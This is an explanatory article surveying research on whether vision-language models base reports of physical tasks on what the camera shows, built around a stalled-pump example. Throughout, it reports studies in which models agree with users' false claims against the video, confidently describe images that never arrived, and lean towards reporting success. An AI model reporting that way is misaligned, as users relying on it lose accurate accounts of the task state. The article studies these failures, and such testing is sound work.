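# Do vision-language models report what the camera shows of a physical task?

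## What it means for a report to rest on the camera feed

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. People now use these models to monitor live camera feeds of physical work, such as someone cooking or assembling a shelf, a robot arm picking up parts, or a machine running unattended. They ask the model what is happening, whether something is moving, or whether anything has gone wrong. The answer is a report on the task state, meaning the physical facts that matter to the task at that moment, such as whether a part is in its slot. The report may come from the picture, the wording of the question, or what usually happens in tasks of that kind, and it reads the same in each case.

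Suppose a camera looks down on a small pump on a laboratory bench. The pump moves water through clear tubing from one beaker to another, and its exposed shaft has a white paint mark. It runs for four minutes and then stalls, with its power light still on. Forty seconds later, a user who is busy with something else asks, "Is it still running?" The right answer is no, and the camera feed shows that the white mark has stopped turning and the water in the second beaker has stopped rising.

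### From the camera to the answer

The model receives the camera feed as still frames, which software on the user's side captures at intervals and sends. For its Live API, the service through which developers connect apps to the Gemini models, Google specifies one frame per second at a recommended 768 by 768 pixels. It warns that this rules out uses that depend on fast-changing video, such as commentary on high-speed sports. The sample program in Google's *Send audio and video streams* repeatedly reads a frame from the webcam, resizes it, compresses it as a JPEG, sends it, and waits one second. The pump's user has therefore sent about forty still pictures since the stall. Motion between two pictures is lost unless it leaves a trace in a later one, such as a higher water level.

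Each picture goes through a vision encoder, the part of the network that handles pixels. The encoder cuts the frame into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. Another component merges neighbouring patches into tokens, the units the language model processes. A text token is a word or part of one, and an image token has the same numerical form. In Qwen3-VL, a model family used in many experiments on this subject, each two-by-two block of patches becomes one token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) gives a count of 880 patches and 220 tokens for a group of two frames in Qwen3. If the pump's shaft fills a fiftieth of the picture, the model gets all its information about the white mark in those two frames from four or five tokens.

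Qwen3-VL puts a text timestamp, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames. *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* (2026) explains that when a group holds two frames, the timestamp gives their mean time. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same method for single frames. The language model receives one long sequence containing the instructions, the timestamps, the image tokens of the earlier and newest frames, the conversation so far and the user's question. It computes its answer from this whole sequence, and nothing in the setup forces the answer to depend on the image tokens.

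A model that only answers questions would leave the stall unreported until somebody asked. *JoyAI-VL-Interaction* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name, with about 8 billion parameters, from the Chinese company JD.com. The model receives a new frame every second by default and each time takes one of three actions. It outputs a marker for silence, outputs a marker for a response followed by text, or gives the user a brief holding reply and passes a hard question to another model in the background. The background model's result arrives some time later, when the pump may be in another state. Because silence is also an output, if the user has said "tell me when it stops", forty silent seconds after the stall amount to forty reports that the pump is running. Silent seconds far outnumber spoken ones in the training data, so to keep the model from learning to stay quiet,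 the developers gave the start of a response 1.5 times the ordinary weight in training and each repeated silence only 0.4 times.

The format also determines how long the model keeps an image. In the configuration that Yao and colleagues evaluated, the most recent 100 seconds stay as image tokens. Older footage is kept only as text, first in up to five summaries of 100 seconds each and then in up to fifteen further-compressed blocks of 500 seconds each, roughly two hours in total. By the time the user asks about the pump, the model has only a line of text about its first minutes, something like "a pump moves water between two beakers", which was true when the model wrote it. *OneStreamer* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also combines a window of recent frames with written captions, and it adds a standby marker for moments when relevant evidence is emerging but is not yet sufficient.

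Commercial services differ in what triggers a report. Yao and colleagues concluded from the public documentation of the system behind Doubao, ByteDance's assistant app, that the server only stores incoming frames while nobody speaks and passes them to the model when the application sends a trigger, so the model cannot react before the next trigger. They found that Gemini's video call, in the app of May and June 2026, answered only about the frame visible when the question was asked. *FLUID* (2026), which uses Google's hosted Live model as a baseline for task guidance, describes that model as deciding by itself when to speak. The two accounts concern different set-ups, and a user who relies on the system to report a stall would need to know which one applies.

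### Where else an answer can come from

The question "Is the pump still running?" suggests that the answer is yes, because "still" implies that the pump was running a moment ago. *TwinPast* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models answer a fair share of multiple-choice video questions correctly from the wording alone.

The user may go further and make a claim, such as "It's still running, I just checked." Agreeing with a user's claim against the evidence is called sycophancy. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) tests for it with false statements from a self-described video expert. Some of these statements reverse what the recording shows, for example by saying that milk pours into a bowl when it pours out. A claim can also appear in the picture itself, for example as a caption over the video that reads "pump running."

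A report can also rest on how the task usually goes. A pump that has run for four minutes will usually run for a fifth, and a pump with its power light on is far more likely to be working than stalled. Such expectations seem to bias reports mostly towards good news. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested vision-language models as judges of robot attempts and found a systematic bias towards "success" when the visual evidence was ambiguous.

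Elapsed time is a separate cue, and the written timestamps make it easy to use. If the transfer normally takes five minutes, "yes, still running" is the more likely answer at 4:40 and "it has finished" is more likely at 6:00, whatever the frames show.

Older frames are perhaps the most deceptive source, because they are real pictures of the pump. Frames from minute three show water moving, but it no longer is.

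All of these cues have some value. A technician with a poor view of the bench would rely on them too, and would often be right. They become a problem when the model uses them instead of a picture that is enough to answer the question, because the user asked it to look at the pump and can't tell from the answer that it didn't.

### A test with two halves

A report is grounded if it depends on the task state the camera recorded. To pass a test of grounding, the answer must change when only the task state changes, and stay the same when only the wording, the user's claim or the clock changes.

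On the bench, the tester films the pump twice from the same position, once stalled and once running, then gives both clips the same timestamps and asks the same question about each. A grounded model answers no for the stalled clip and yes for the running one. The tester then keeps the stalled clip and changes the wording of the question ("Has it stopped?", "It's running fine, isn't it?") or the timestamp (0:40 in place of 4:40). The model must still report that the pump has stalled, though "no" becomes "yes" when the question is "Has it stopped?" A model needs to pass both tests, because one that answers "stopped" to everything would pass only the second, and one that follows the picture until a user contradicts it would pass only the first.

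If the pump has an opaque housing and the tubing is out of view, clips of a stalled pump and a running one may look identical. A model giving a grounded report would then state that the picture doesn't show whether the pump is running. A user who says "I pulled the plug" may be adding a fact from outside the frame, and a good report can include it, attributed to the user. The task instructions are also legitimately relevant, because a motionless pump is a fault during the transfer but correct after it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant*, point out more generally that an action that looks plausible by itself can be an error at the wrong place in a sequence. The instructions may therefore change whether a stopped pump counts as a fault, but they don't change whether it has stopped.

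Researchers have built working versions of both halves. Yang and colleagues assembled 350 pairs of videos of general subjects that share their last stretch, the question and the answer options, and differ only in earlier events and hence in the correct answer. A model earns credit for a pair only if it gets both right. Qwen3-VL-8B with just the four most recent frames, which are the same in both videos, got 42% of individual answers right and 0% of pairs. With up to 64 frames from across the video it reached 60% and 34%. The pair score is the product of two quantities:

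pair score = (share of pairs with two different valid answers) × (share of those pairs with both answers right)

Qwen3-VL-8B, given 64 frames, gave different, usable answers to the two histories in 48.3% of pairs and got both right in 70.4% of those, so it solved about 34% of all pairs. In the other 51.7%, it gave the same answer to both histories or no usable answer. JoyAI-VL-Interaction, working from the stream, solved 33.7% of pairs. Gemini 4 Argon, one of the newest models at the time of the test, received each complete video and solved 91.4%, compared with 88.3% for people who could replay the clips. At least some current models can therefore do well on the state half of the test when the recordings are short and the feed isn't live.

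In the same study, DeepSeek-Flash still gave different answers in 13% of pairs when both members of the pair were the same four frames, because its output varies from one call to the next. So if a model's answer changes when the pump clips are swapped, the swap may not be the cause. Yang and colleagues correct for this by taking the number of pairs in which both answers were correct and subtracting the number in which each video got the other's correct answer, since random variation produces both equally often. For the identical frames, the difference was close to zero.

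Two studies left the filmed scene unchanged and varied other information given to the model. *VisualTrust* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) kept the video and the question fixed and changed only a line of text laid over the picture. Eleven models averaged 90.1% accuracy with no claim on the screen and 51.9% with a false one. In nearly all the new errors, the model gave the answer that the false claim asserted. *Speak When You See It* (Chen, 2026) tested models that watch a person cook and judge whether a step is complete, and rescaled the timestamps between the frames. The models Chen had trained to ignore elapsed time hardly changed their judgments, while models without that training lost much of their ability to tell finished steps from unfinished ones.

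A report can be correct without resting on the camera feed. If a model reports that a pump is running, but would have reported the same with the pump stalled, its answer is correct but not based on the video. The same is true if the pump has stalled and the model reports this only because the user said, "I think it's stopped." Zhu and colleagues found that average accuracy rose from 90.1% to 98.5% when the line of text over the picture was true. The video was no clearer, so the extra correct answers presumably came from the text.

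Asking the model for its evidence helps less than one might hope. *EG-VQA* (2026) scores answers and supporting evidence separately, and on one of its tests Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 27.96 for correct answers and 3.33 for evidence. Even when the evidence a model cites is plausible, it may not be what produced the answer. Some of the models Zhu and colleagues tested cited the false caption as evidence and explained away the conflicting scene.

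A stale answer is a separate error, in which the model reports the wrong moment. When the pump has stalled, "yes, water is moving through the tube" may rest entirely on frames from before the stall. The answer still depends on the recording, and would have been different had the pump never started. Yang and colleagues give an example with an oven door, which goes from open to closed in one video and from closed to open in another. Asked about the later state, ReKV, a system that stores and retrieves parts of long videos, reported the initial state both times, although it had received frames of both states. Its answers were wrong even though they depended on the video. A tester can tell the two errors apart by changing the early part of the pump recording and the last forty seconds separately. The errors also need different remedies, because more recent frames won't help a model that is merely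 agreeing with its user.

### Four errors and how to count them

A report can be wrong in several ways, with different consequences. A missed fault is a failure to report a problem, as when the pump stalls and the monitoring model reports nothing or reports that all is well. A false success is a report that a step or task succeeded when it did not, such as "the transfer is complete" when half the water is still in the first beaker. A hallucinated event is one that the model reports but that did not happen in the recording, such as "the pump stopped briefly and restarted". A false alarm is a report of a fault when there is none. These errors can overlap. If a model only has to label a finished attempt as a success or failure, every missed fault is also a false success, and an invented leak is both a hallucinated event and a false alarm.

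Plain accuracy, the share of all cases judged correctly, can be high even when a model misses every fault. If 10 of 100 clips of the pump contain a fault, a program that always answers "fine" is right 90 times. Four other measures are more informative. Recall is the share of real faults that the model reports. Precision is the share of its fault reports that are true. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either is low. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of faults caught and the share of fault-free clips passed, and guessing gives 0.50.

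| Who judges the 100 clips | Faults caught | Good clips passed | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "fine" | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 90% | 0 | none to count | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always answers "fault" | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 10% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| An imperfect but useful monitor | 8 of 10 | 72 of 90 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

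The useful monitor has lower accuracy than the program that ignores the camera feed. Navasardyan and colleagues report balanced accuracy because their collections of robot clips contain unequal numbers of failures and successes. High recall alone doesn't show that a monitor is useful either. Li and colleagues list a version of PREGO, a method that uses a language model to predict a person's next action, with 86.7% recall on recordings of people pitching a tent. Its precision was 10.7%, meaning about nine in ten of its alarms were false, and its F1 was 19.1%.

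A program that never speaks during a live stream, like one that always answers "fine", doesn't need the camera feed. Yao and colleagues report results on SVI-Bench, a test of streaming assistants that separately scores whether a system speaks when an event calls for it and whether it stays quiet otherwise. Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro scored 17 out of 100 on speaking and 92 on silence, while JoyAI-VL-Interaction scored 29 and 55. The overall result uses the lower of the two scores on each item, so a system gets no credit for silence alone.

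A good F1 score also doesn't show that a system used the video. Chen wrote a timer that never receives the video, raises an alarm 25 seconds into every step and declares the step complete at 30 seconds. On Ego-MC-Bench, a benchmark for guidance through physical tasks, it reached an F1 of 0.373 for mistakes, above the best published result of 0.27. It confirmed no step in time, so it did well only on the mistake measure. The scoring accepts an alarm within 15 seconds of the annotated moment, a window wide enough that an alarm set for a fixed time can fall inside it.

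Small error rates also add up during live monitoring. Chen uses "check" for each time the software queries the model about the current state, which the benchmark does every five seconds. If a model had an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm at each check, it would have a 46% chance of raising at least one in a minute of watching a healthy pump, or 95% with a check every second. Real errors are not independent. In 83% of the steps that Qwen3-VL-2B got wrong by raising a false alarm, the first false alarm came at the first check.

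## Experiments that change the video or the user's claim

Tests like the one on the pump change one input and keep the rest. Researchers have run them on recordings of cooking, housework and driving, with thousands of questions at a time. Some tests alter the recording, some add a false claim to the question, and some remove the picture without telling the model. Researchers know beforehand which answer the picture supports and which answer the model would give if it relied on what usually happens or agreed with the user, so they can often tell what caused a wrong answer.

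The widest collection of such tests is REVEAL, introduced in February 2026 in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*. Its five tests together include about 1,500 videos and 4,600 questions. The team tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, three sizes of the open Qwen2.5-VL (7, 32 and 72 billion parameters) and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, an older open model. All have newer successors. Five people did the same tasks for comparison. The table gives scores in percent, with some tests split into parts.

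| Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a user's false claim | 89.6 | 78.9 | 48.1 | 38.6 |
| Recognise that the video is blank | 100 | 8.5 | 22.0 | 14.9 |
| Follow cooking steps shown in an unusual order | 94.9 | 69.1 | 24.5 | 16.0 |
| Notice a tint, noise or a pasted-in object | 93.0 | 91.3 | 78.8 | 56.2 |
| Notice reversed, shuffled or missing footage | 97.0 | 30.6 | 9.3 | 2.8 |
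| Pick the right sequence of steps after a cut | 82 | 70 | 64 | 40 |
| Describe a cut video without adding the missing step | 78 | 38 | 32 | 25 |
| Answer about a masked video, with the option to decline | 92 | 8 | 19 | not tested |
| Name the camera's movement | 98 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 18.0 |
| Detect lane changes from a moving car (F1) | 100 | 31.4 | 27.2 | 24.0 |

REVEAL reports human accuracy of 89–100%, but this range omits the scores of 82% and 78% on cut videos. The later version of the paper, from a workshop at a 2026 machine-learning conference, gives the range as 78–100%.

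### False claims about an unedited recording

The sycophancy test uses 186 clips from Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of daily activities. For each clip, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote true statements and slightly altered versions that are false. The alterations swap the order of two actions, replace an action with a similar one (mincing instead of slicing), reverse a change of state (closing a drawer instead of opening it), or change an object's attribute (a wooden table instead of a glass one). The model under test receives the clip and a message from a user who claims to have studied it and seen what the false statement describes. The model must then agree or disagree with the user.

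Random guessing would reject half of these claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 78.9%, GPT-5-nano about half, and the open models between 26% and 39%, so the open models tend to agree with the claims. The claims that reverse a change of state are the most similar to a user's claim that a stalled pump is running. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 81.0% of those, GPT-5-nano 49.1% and the largest Qwen2.5-VL 40.2%. The team's figures hardly differ between types of claim, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on object attributes, although the team describes models as weaker on claims about time than on claims about objects.

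Two checks support the test. Five annotators examined 400 of the false statements and agreed unanimously that 96% described something absent from the video. Writing the statements also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro no visible advantage, since it rejected a larger share of those written by Qwen2.5-VL-7B (83.4%) than of its own.

The score counts only false claims, so a model that disagreed with every user would get 100%. Gemini's 78.9% therefore doesn't by itself show that it used the video. A fair test would include true claims too. The low scores are easier to interpret, because a model that rejects only 30% of false claims agrees too often, however it responds to true ones.

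The later version adds larger and smaller models, for a total of 11. Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters rejected 41.0% of the false claims, hardly more than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The team also tested two models before and after the training that teaches them to follow users' instructions. The share of false claims rejected fell from 37.8% to 29.1% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 32.4% to 25.7% for the 2-billion-parameter version. Instruction training therefore seems to make the problem worse, though both models already agreed with most false claims before it.

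A user can also include a false claim in a question without stating it outright. *EGOILLUSION* (Seth, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) contains 8,000 such questions about 1,400 first-person videos, most of them between 30 seconds and five minutes long. For half of the questions, annotators replaced the object a person handles with another one visible in the scene, so that "Did the person cut the banana?" became "Did the person cut the orange?" For a quarter, they reversed the order of events. For the last quarter, they changed the type of question and inserted an absent object, turning "Where did the person leave their keys?" into "Why did the person leave their hat?", which a model can answer correctly only by rejecting the premise.

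Gemini 1.5 Pro did best of the ten models, with 59.4%, against 86.1% for people. Guessing on a yes-or-no question gives 50%. One group of questions concerns changes in an object's state, such as whether someone put the blender jar down after taking it. People answered 91.1% of those correctly, GPT-4o 58.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 56.5%. Most of the wrong yes-or-no answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro and MiniCPM, an open model, were "yes". Unlike REVEAL's sycophancy test, this set includes questions whose correct answer is "yes", so a model that always answered "no" wouldn't score well. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the result is best read as describing how the error works, not how common it is now.

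### Blank screens and missing images

REVEAL's second test shuffles the steps in 201 videos from YouCook2, a set of instructional cooking videos with labeled steps. Cooking steps usually follow a familiar order, so shuffling them helps show whether a model reports what it sees or what it expects. In one example, the new order is serving, cutting, seasoning and boiling. When asked for the last action, a model that relies on the usual order answers "serve" instead of "boil water". The team also replaced every frame with black and kept the question, which makes the correct choice the option saying that the video doesn't show the answer.

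Gemini 2.5 Pro answered according to the shuffled order in 69.1% of cases. The Qwen2.5-VL models did so in only 14–20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because they often chose the answer that matched the recipe instead. Depending on the model, that answer made up 55–68% of all wrong answers, compared with the third expected if errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options.

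On black video, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct option only 8.5% of the time, and with a full minute of black it almost never did. The later version adds a third condition that pairs the cooking question with an unrelated video, and there the model was right 72.4% of the time. It apparently recognised a wrong scene much more easily than a missing one. This is a problem for someone monitoring a pump, because a camera is more likely to be covered or dead than to show the wrong scene. GPT-5-nano's result on black video is uncertain because the first paper's main table gives 22.0%, while its appendix and the later version give about 56%.

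In the Stanford University study *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models no image at all. They wrote questions about an accompanying picture in 20 subject areas, then removed the pictures without telling the models. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants confidently described visual details in over 60% of cases on average. When the prompt included extra instructions of the kind evaluators commonly add, most models did so 90–100% of the time. The invented details included specific car number plates and expiry dates.

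Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage and distinguish it from ordinary hallucination. A model that hallucinates adds a false detail to something real, such as a second beaker to a picture of a bench with one. In a mirage, no picture has arrived, but the model describes one as if it were present and bases the rest of the conversation on that description. A user can catch the false beaker by comparing the report with the picture, but may not know when a picture has failed to arrive. The researchers count an answer as a mirage only if it expresses no doubt and does not acknowledge that the image is hypothetical.

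They then measured how much of the models' benchmark accuracy survived without images:

mirage score = accuracy without the images ÷ accuracy with them

The mirage score, a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them, averaged 70–80% across Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Two of the six benchmarks, Video-MME and Video-MMMU, consist of video questions. The score somewhat overstates the problem because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. On a four-option test, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them would still have a mirage score of 31%, though that is far below the 70–80% average.

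Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that it had no image and should guess. Its accuracy was markedly lower than when it simply assumed there was an image, although it had the same information in both conditions. They suggest that an explicit instruction to guess makes the model more cautious. Testers use a video-blind baseline, a rule or model that answers without seeing the frames, to find out how much of a score doesn't depend on vision. If they get this baseline by asking a model to guess, its score will be too low, and they will attribute to the images some correct answers that came from the text. The Stanford researchers built a stronger baseline by training a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays with the images removed. On questions it had not seen in training, it outscored every leading model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

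A model that can answer without a picture may still use the picture when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) deals with this difficulty directly. It writes the two answers as

r_img = M(x, q) and r_∅ = M(∅, q)

where M is the model, x the image, q the question and ∅ the missing image. Nobody can tell from r_img alone whether it rests on the image, so the study compares it with r_∅ and treats the result only as an indirect label. A user could make the same comparison with a live monitor by sending the question a second time without frames. One matching pair would mean little, since "the pump is running" is the likely answer either way on a good day. If the answers still matched over many recordings, including some with a stall, the frames would be contributing nothing.

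### Reversed, cut and masked events

REVEAL's third test uses edited recordings of household activity. Some edits are visible in a single frame, such as a colour tint or a pasted-in bus. Others are visible only across frames, such as reversed footage, a shuffled five-second stretch or eight missing seconds. Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed 91.3% of the first kind and 30.6% of the second, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B noticed 56.2% and 2.8%. People did slightly better on the second kind than on the first.

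A viewer might notice a cut but not think it worth mentioning, since cuts are common in ordinary films. The procedure therefore asked each model first to describe the video, then to say whether it contained anything anomalous, and finally to look for named irregularities such as reversed motion or abrupt cuts. Another language model judged the three answers together and gave credit even for a vague mention of the irregularity. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano received a reversed recording of someone pouring water into a cup and reported no anomaly, although the water level in the beaker was rising.

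For a second part of the test, the team removed one step from each of 100 videos and asked for a one-sentence description of what remained. Only 38% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions kept to the visible actions, compared with 78% of people's. The removed steps had really taken place. If an egg is whole before the cut and frying after it, a model that mentions cracking the egg is right about what happened, but the recording doesn't show it. Reporting a step that someone actually skipped would be a hallucinated event and often a false success as well. This test doesn't measure whether a model would make that error, because the later frames look different when a step is skipped.

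In the fourth test, the team copied every frame four times and covered 75% of each copy with black strips, leaving a different quarter visible each time, so four successive frames together show the whole scene. People watching at full speed can still make out the scene, and they correctly answered 92% of questions about the order and timing of events. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 80% on the original clips to 40% on the masked ones. When the model was also given the option to decline, its accuracy fell from 74% to 8%. REVEAL counts this larger drop as the more serious failure, but declining to answer about a picture that is three-quarters black is close to what a user would want from a monitor.

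The copying raised the clips to 96 frames per second, but the team lists only 24 sampled frames per second for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75 in total for GPT-5-nano. A model that takes every fourth frame could receive the same quarter of the scene each time. To avoid this, the team added a simpler version with only four frames, each containing one quarter of a still image, and asked questions that need more than one quarter, such as reading a word that runs across the middle. People answered 84 of 100 correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 40 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B 6. In the later version, the team put the same four frames side by side in one picture, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose to 76 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B's to 54. Since the evidence was identical, much of the difficulty must lie in combining frames. A pump monitor also has to combine frames, because a single frame can't show the shaft turning.

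In the last test, the team simulated a camera zooming in and out, panning left and right, and tilting up and down over computer-made scenes of motionless objects. People named the camera's movement correctly in 98% of cases and the models in about 14–20%, roughly the level of guessing. (Gemini 2.5 Pro's listed average of 20% doesn't fit its six separate scores, which lie between 22% and 26%.) Longer clips, higher frame rates and stronger movements didn't help, and a version with proper three-dimensional perspective raised scores by only about 2%.

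The team also asked about lane changes in real recordings from moving cars. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected the lane change in 24 of the 118 clips that had one. Its published accuracy and F1 imply about 11 false alarms on the 82 clips without a lane change, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.53. The usual wrong answer was that the car had stayed in its lane. A monitor with the same bias would miss the pump's stall and report that nothing had changed.

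### Where the picture loses its influence

A model may fail because its vision encoder never captured the relevant fact, or because the encoder captured it but something else determined the answer. The later version of REVEAL tries to distinguish these causes by examining the internals of open Qwen models.

One method is a linear probe, a very simple classifier trained to predict a fact from the model's internal numbers at some stage. If it succeeds, the fact was available at that stage. The team trained probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to tell forward from reversed video, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 73.1% at the output of the vision encoder, 67.9% at the ninth layer of the language model, and 51.4% at the eighteenth. For camera movement, where guessing among four answers gives 25%, accuracy was 39.3% at the encoder and never higher at later stages. Information about the direction of time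 therefore seems to reach the language model and get lost there, while most information about camera movement seems never to reach it.

The remedies would differ, since better training of the language model can't restore what the encoder left out. But the evidence is limited, because a linear probe misses information stored in a more complicated form. The team also read the language model only at the last image token, and by the eighteenth layer the information could have moved to the question's tokens. The explanation for the failure to combine frames is even less certain, because the main text describes an encoder with no connections between frames or between separate windows of the picture, while the appendix mentions four layers that connect everything.

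The most striking measurement concerns the first word of the answer. Before producing it, a model assigns a probability to every possible word, and the team compared these probabilities for different videos using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) × log[P(w) / Q(w)]

Here P(w) is the probability of word w with the real video and Q(w) its probability with a substitute. The sum is zero if the video makes no difference. With a neutral question ("What is happening in this video?"), Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a divergence of 4.27 between real and black video, and 1.98 between real video and random noise. With a question that spelled out the cooking steps, the figures fell to 0.48 and 0.10, so the model would begin its answer in nearly the same way whether it received the cooking video or random noise.

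The abstract attributes this behaviour to several models, but the measurements come from this one. Part of the fall may also come from the format of the questions rather than how strongly they suggest an answer. The neutral question invites a description, which can open in many ways, while the other lists options, which makes a few openings likely whatever the video contains. To test the strength of suggestion, the team kept one real video and varied the wording. The divergence from black video was 4.27 for a neutral question, 2.06 for a weaker suggestion, 2.24 for a stronger one, and 0.48 for an assertive statement. The middle values don't show the steady decline that the team describes, but the video clearly had the least influence under the assertive wording.

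The models' attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next computation, are consistent with this. When a user asserted something false, the share of attention on video tokens fell by about 5 percentage points on average in the two instruction-trained Qwen models and by about 2 in the one without instruction training. In the last layers of the instruction-trained models, the drop reached about 15 points. The team notes that this attention is correlated with the answer but may not cause it.

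### Errors that outlast a bad picture

In the experiments described so far, the picture was good, bad or absent for the whole recording. On a real bench, its quality can change partway through, for example when a lens fogs up or a cable drops data for a few seconds. Wan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Iterative Refinement and the DIQ-H Benchmark for Evaluating VLM Robustness*, simulated motion blur, sensor noise and heavy compression in the first part of an image sequence, returned to clean frames, and asked questions throughout. Other sequences degrade late or intermittently. The main interest is in errors that start while the picture is degraded and continue after it clears.

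Their recovery rate is the share of a model's errors that it has corrected by its final answer. GPT-4o corrected 78.5%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 75.3%, Qwen2-VL-72B 58.3% and Phi-3-Vision, a small model from Microsoft, 38.9%. On the pump bench, a model that mistook a blurred tube for a leaking one might keep reporting the leak even when shown a clear picture. A likely reason is that the model's own earlier answer is still in the conversation and misleads it as a user's false claim would.

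The exact numbers deserve little weight. Wan and colleagues had models produce the reference answers to save human labour, and they found that the refined answers were 83.3% accurate against human-verified labels. The answer key's error rate of about 17% is as large as the hallucination rates of the best models, which were 15.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 16.7% for GPT-4o. They also don't give the number of sequences, and all the models they tested were from 2024 or earlier. The design is worth reusing with newer models, preferably with a control in which the same final frames follow a clean beginning.

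### A confident user and a visible fault

None of these experiments used video of a machine breaking down, but their results allow some predictions about the pump, for the models tested and perhaps for others that behave the same way.

Suppose the shaft has visibly stopped and the user says, "It's fine." This is a false claim about a change of state. If REVEAL's rates carried over, Gemini 2.5 Pro would agree and miss the fault about one time in five, GPT-5-nano about half the time and Qwen2.5-VL-72B about six times in ten. Models would also tend to assume the pump is still running, because pumps usually are and models rarely noticed departures from the normal course of events. An assertive remark should mislead them more than a hesitant one.

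Suppose the pump is working and the user asks, "What's broken?" The question assumes a fault, much as "Why did the person leave their hat?" assumes a hat. On EgoIllusion's questions that mention an absent object, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 53.9% and GPT-4o 54.2%. In the mirage study, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without sending any images. Diseases taken together, including heart attacks and skin cancer, were far more common in its answers than normal findings. A request for a diagnosis suggests that there is something to diagnose, so by analogy "What's broken?" should produce false alarms, some with invented details such as a worn seal.

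This is consistent with the earlier finding that models judging robot attempts lean towards "success" if the direction of the error depends on the question. In that case, it makes little sense to call a model generally too optimistic or too alarmist about machines without stating how the user asked.

A tester could examine this with four recordings of equal length, pairing a stalled pump and a running one with each of "It's fine" and "What's broken?" A model that ignores the video and agrees with the user will be correct whenever the user is, so only the two combinations where the user is wrong are informative. People running informal trials often film a broken machine and ask what's wrong with it, but a correct answer then shows only that the model can name a fault it has been told about. A neutral question, such as "Is the white mark on the shaft turning?", avoids most of the suggestion.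 The divergence figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B give some reason to expect better answers to neutral questions, although wrongly answering "yes" was still the most common error even on plain yes-or-no questions.

### How far two objections go

One objection to these experiments is that edited videos are unnatural. A model trained on ordinary footage has had no reason to learn what a candle growing longer as it burns looks like. This objection applies most to the reversed and masked videos. The good human scores answer it only partly, since people watch at full speed and the models receive a selection of frames. The side-by-side control is a better answer, because scores rose sharply even though the odd-looking material stayed the same. The objection does not apply to the sycophancy test, EgoIllusion or the lane-change clips, which use unedited videos. Black frames, blur and compression are also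 ordinary in camera feeds.

The other objection is that trusting the user can be reasonable when vision is weak. Probability theory supports it:

odds of a stall = odds beforehand × weight of the picture × weight of the user's claim

Each weight is the probability of that evidence if the pump has stalled, divided by its probability if the pump is running. If the odds are even beforehand and a user who is right nine times out of ten says the pump is fine, the claim's weight is 1/9. If the model reads the picture as showing a stall and such readings are right 70% of the time, the picture's weight is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The chance of a stall is then 21%, so the model should agree with the user. If its readings are right 98% of the time, the picture's weight is 49, the chance of a stall rises to 84%, and the model should disagree with the user.

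The same reasoning casts doubt on one of REVEAL's conclusions. A signal that distinguishes reversed from forward video 73.1% of the time has a weight of about 2.7. If one video in a hundred ran backwards, a video that looked reversed would still have a 97% chance of running forwards. REVEAL describes expectations overriding visual evidence, but that model, at least, could be making sensible use of poor evidence. The fault would then lie more with the encoder than with the language model.

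To rule out weak vision as the explanation, an experiment has to show that the model could read the picture. REVEAL's sycophancy test doesn't show this, because the team reports no scores for the same facts without a user's claim. The experiment by Zhu and colleagues with text laid over the video does show it. Their models usually answered correctly when no claim was on the screen, so weak vision can't explain most of the drop in accuracy under false claims. The strength-of-suggestion test is less decisive, because a sensible listener also gives more weight to a confident speaker. The models' behavior in the comparison with random noise is harder to justify, because a model that gave the video proper weight would rely on the user far more when the frames were random noise than when they showed the kitchen.

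The objection has little force for blank and missing images. They provide no evidence against the user's claim, but the user asked what the picture shows, so the correct answer is that the image is blank or missing. The objection is also weak for Wan and colleagues' clean final frames, provided the model can read them. Even when the user's claim is more reliable than the model's reading of the image, the model can attribute the claim to the user, though that answer can't earn credit on REVEAL's sycophancy test, which allows only "agree" or "disagree".

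## Experiments on motion, stillness and small changes

Even a neutral question about motion can be hard to answer from still pictures. Suppose a spindle with one painted mark turns exactly once a second, and the camera sends one frame a second. The mark is in the same place in every frame, so neither a person nor a model could tell from the pictures whether the spindle is turning or has stopped.

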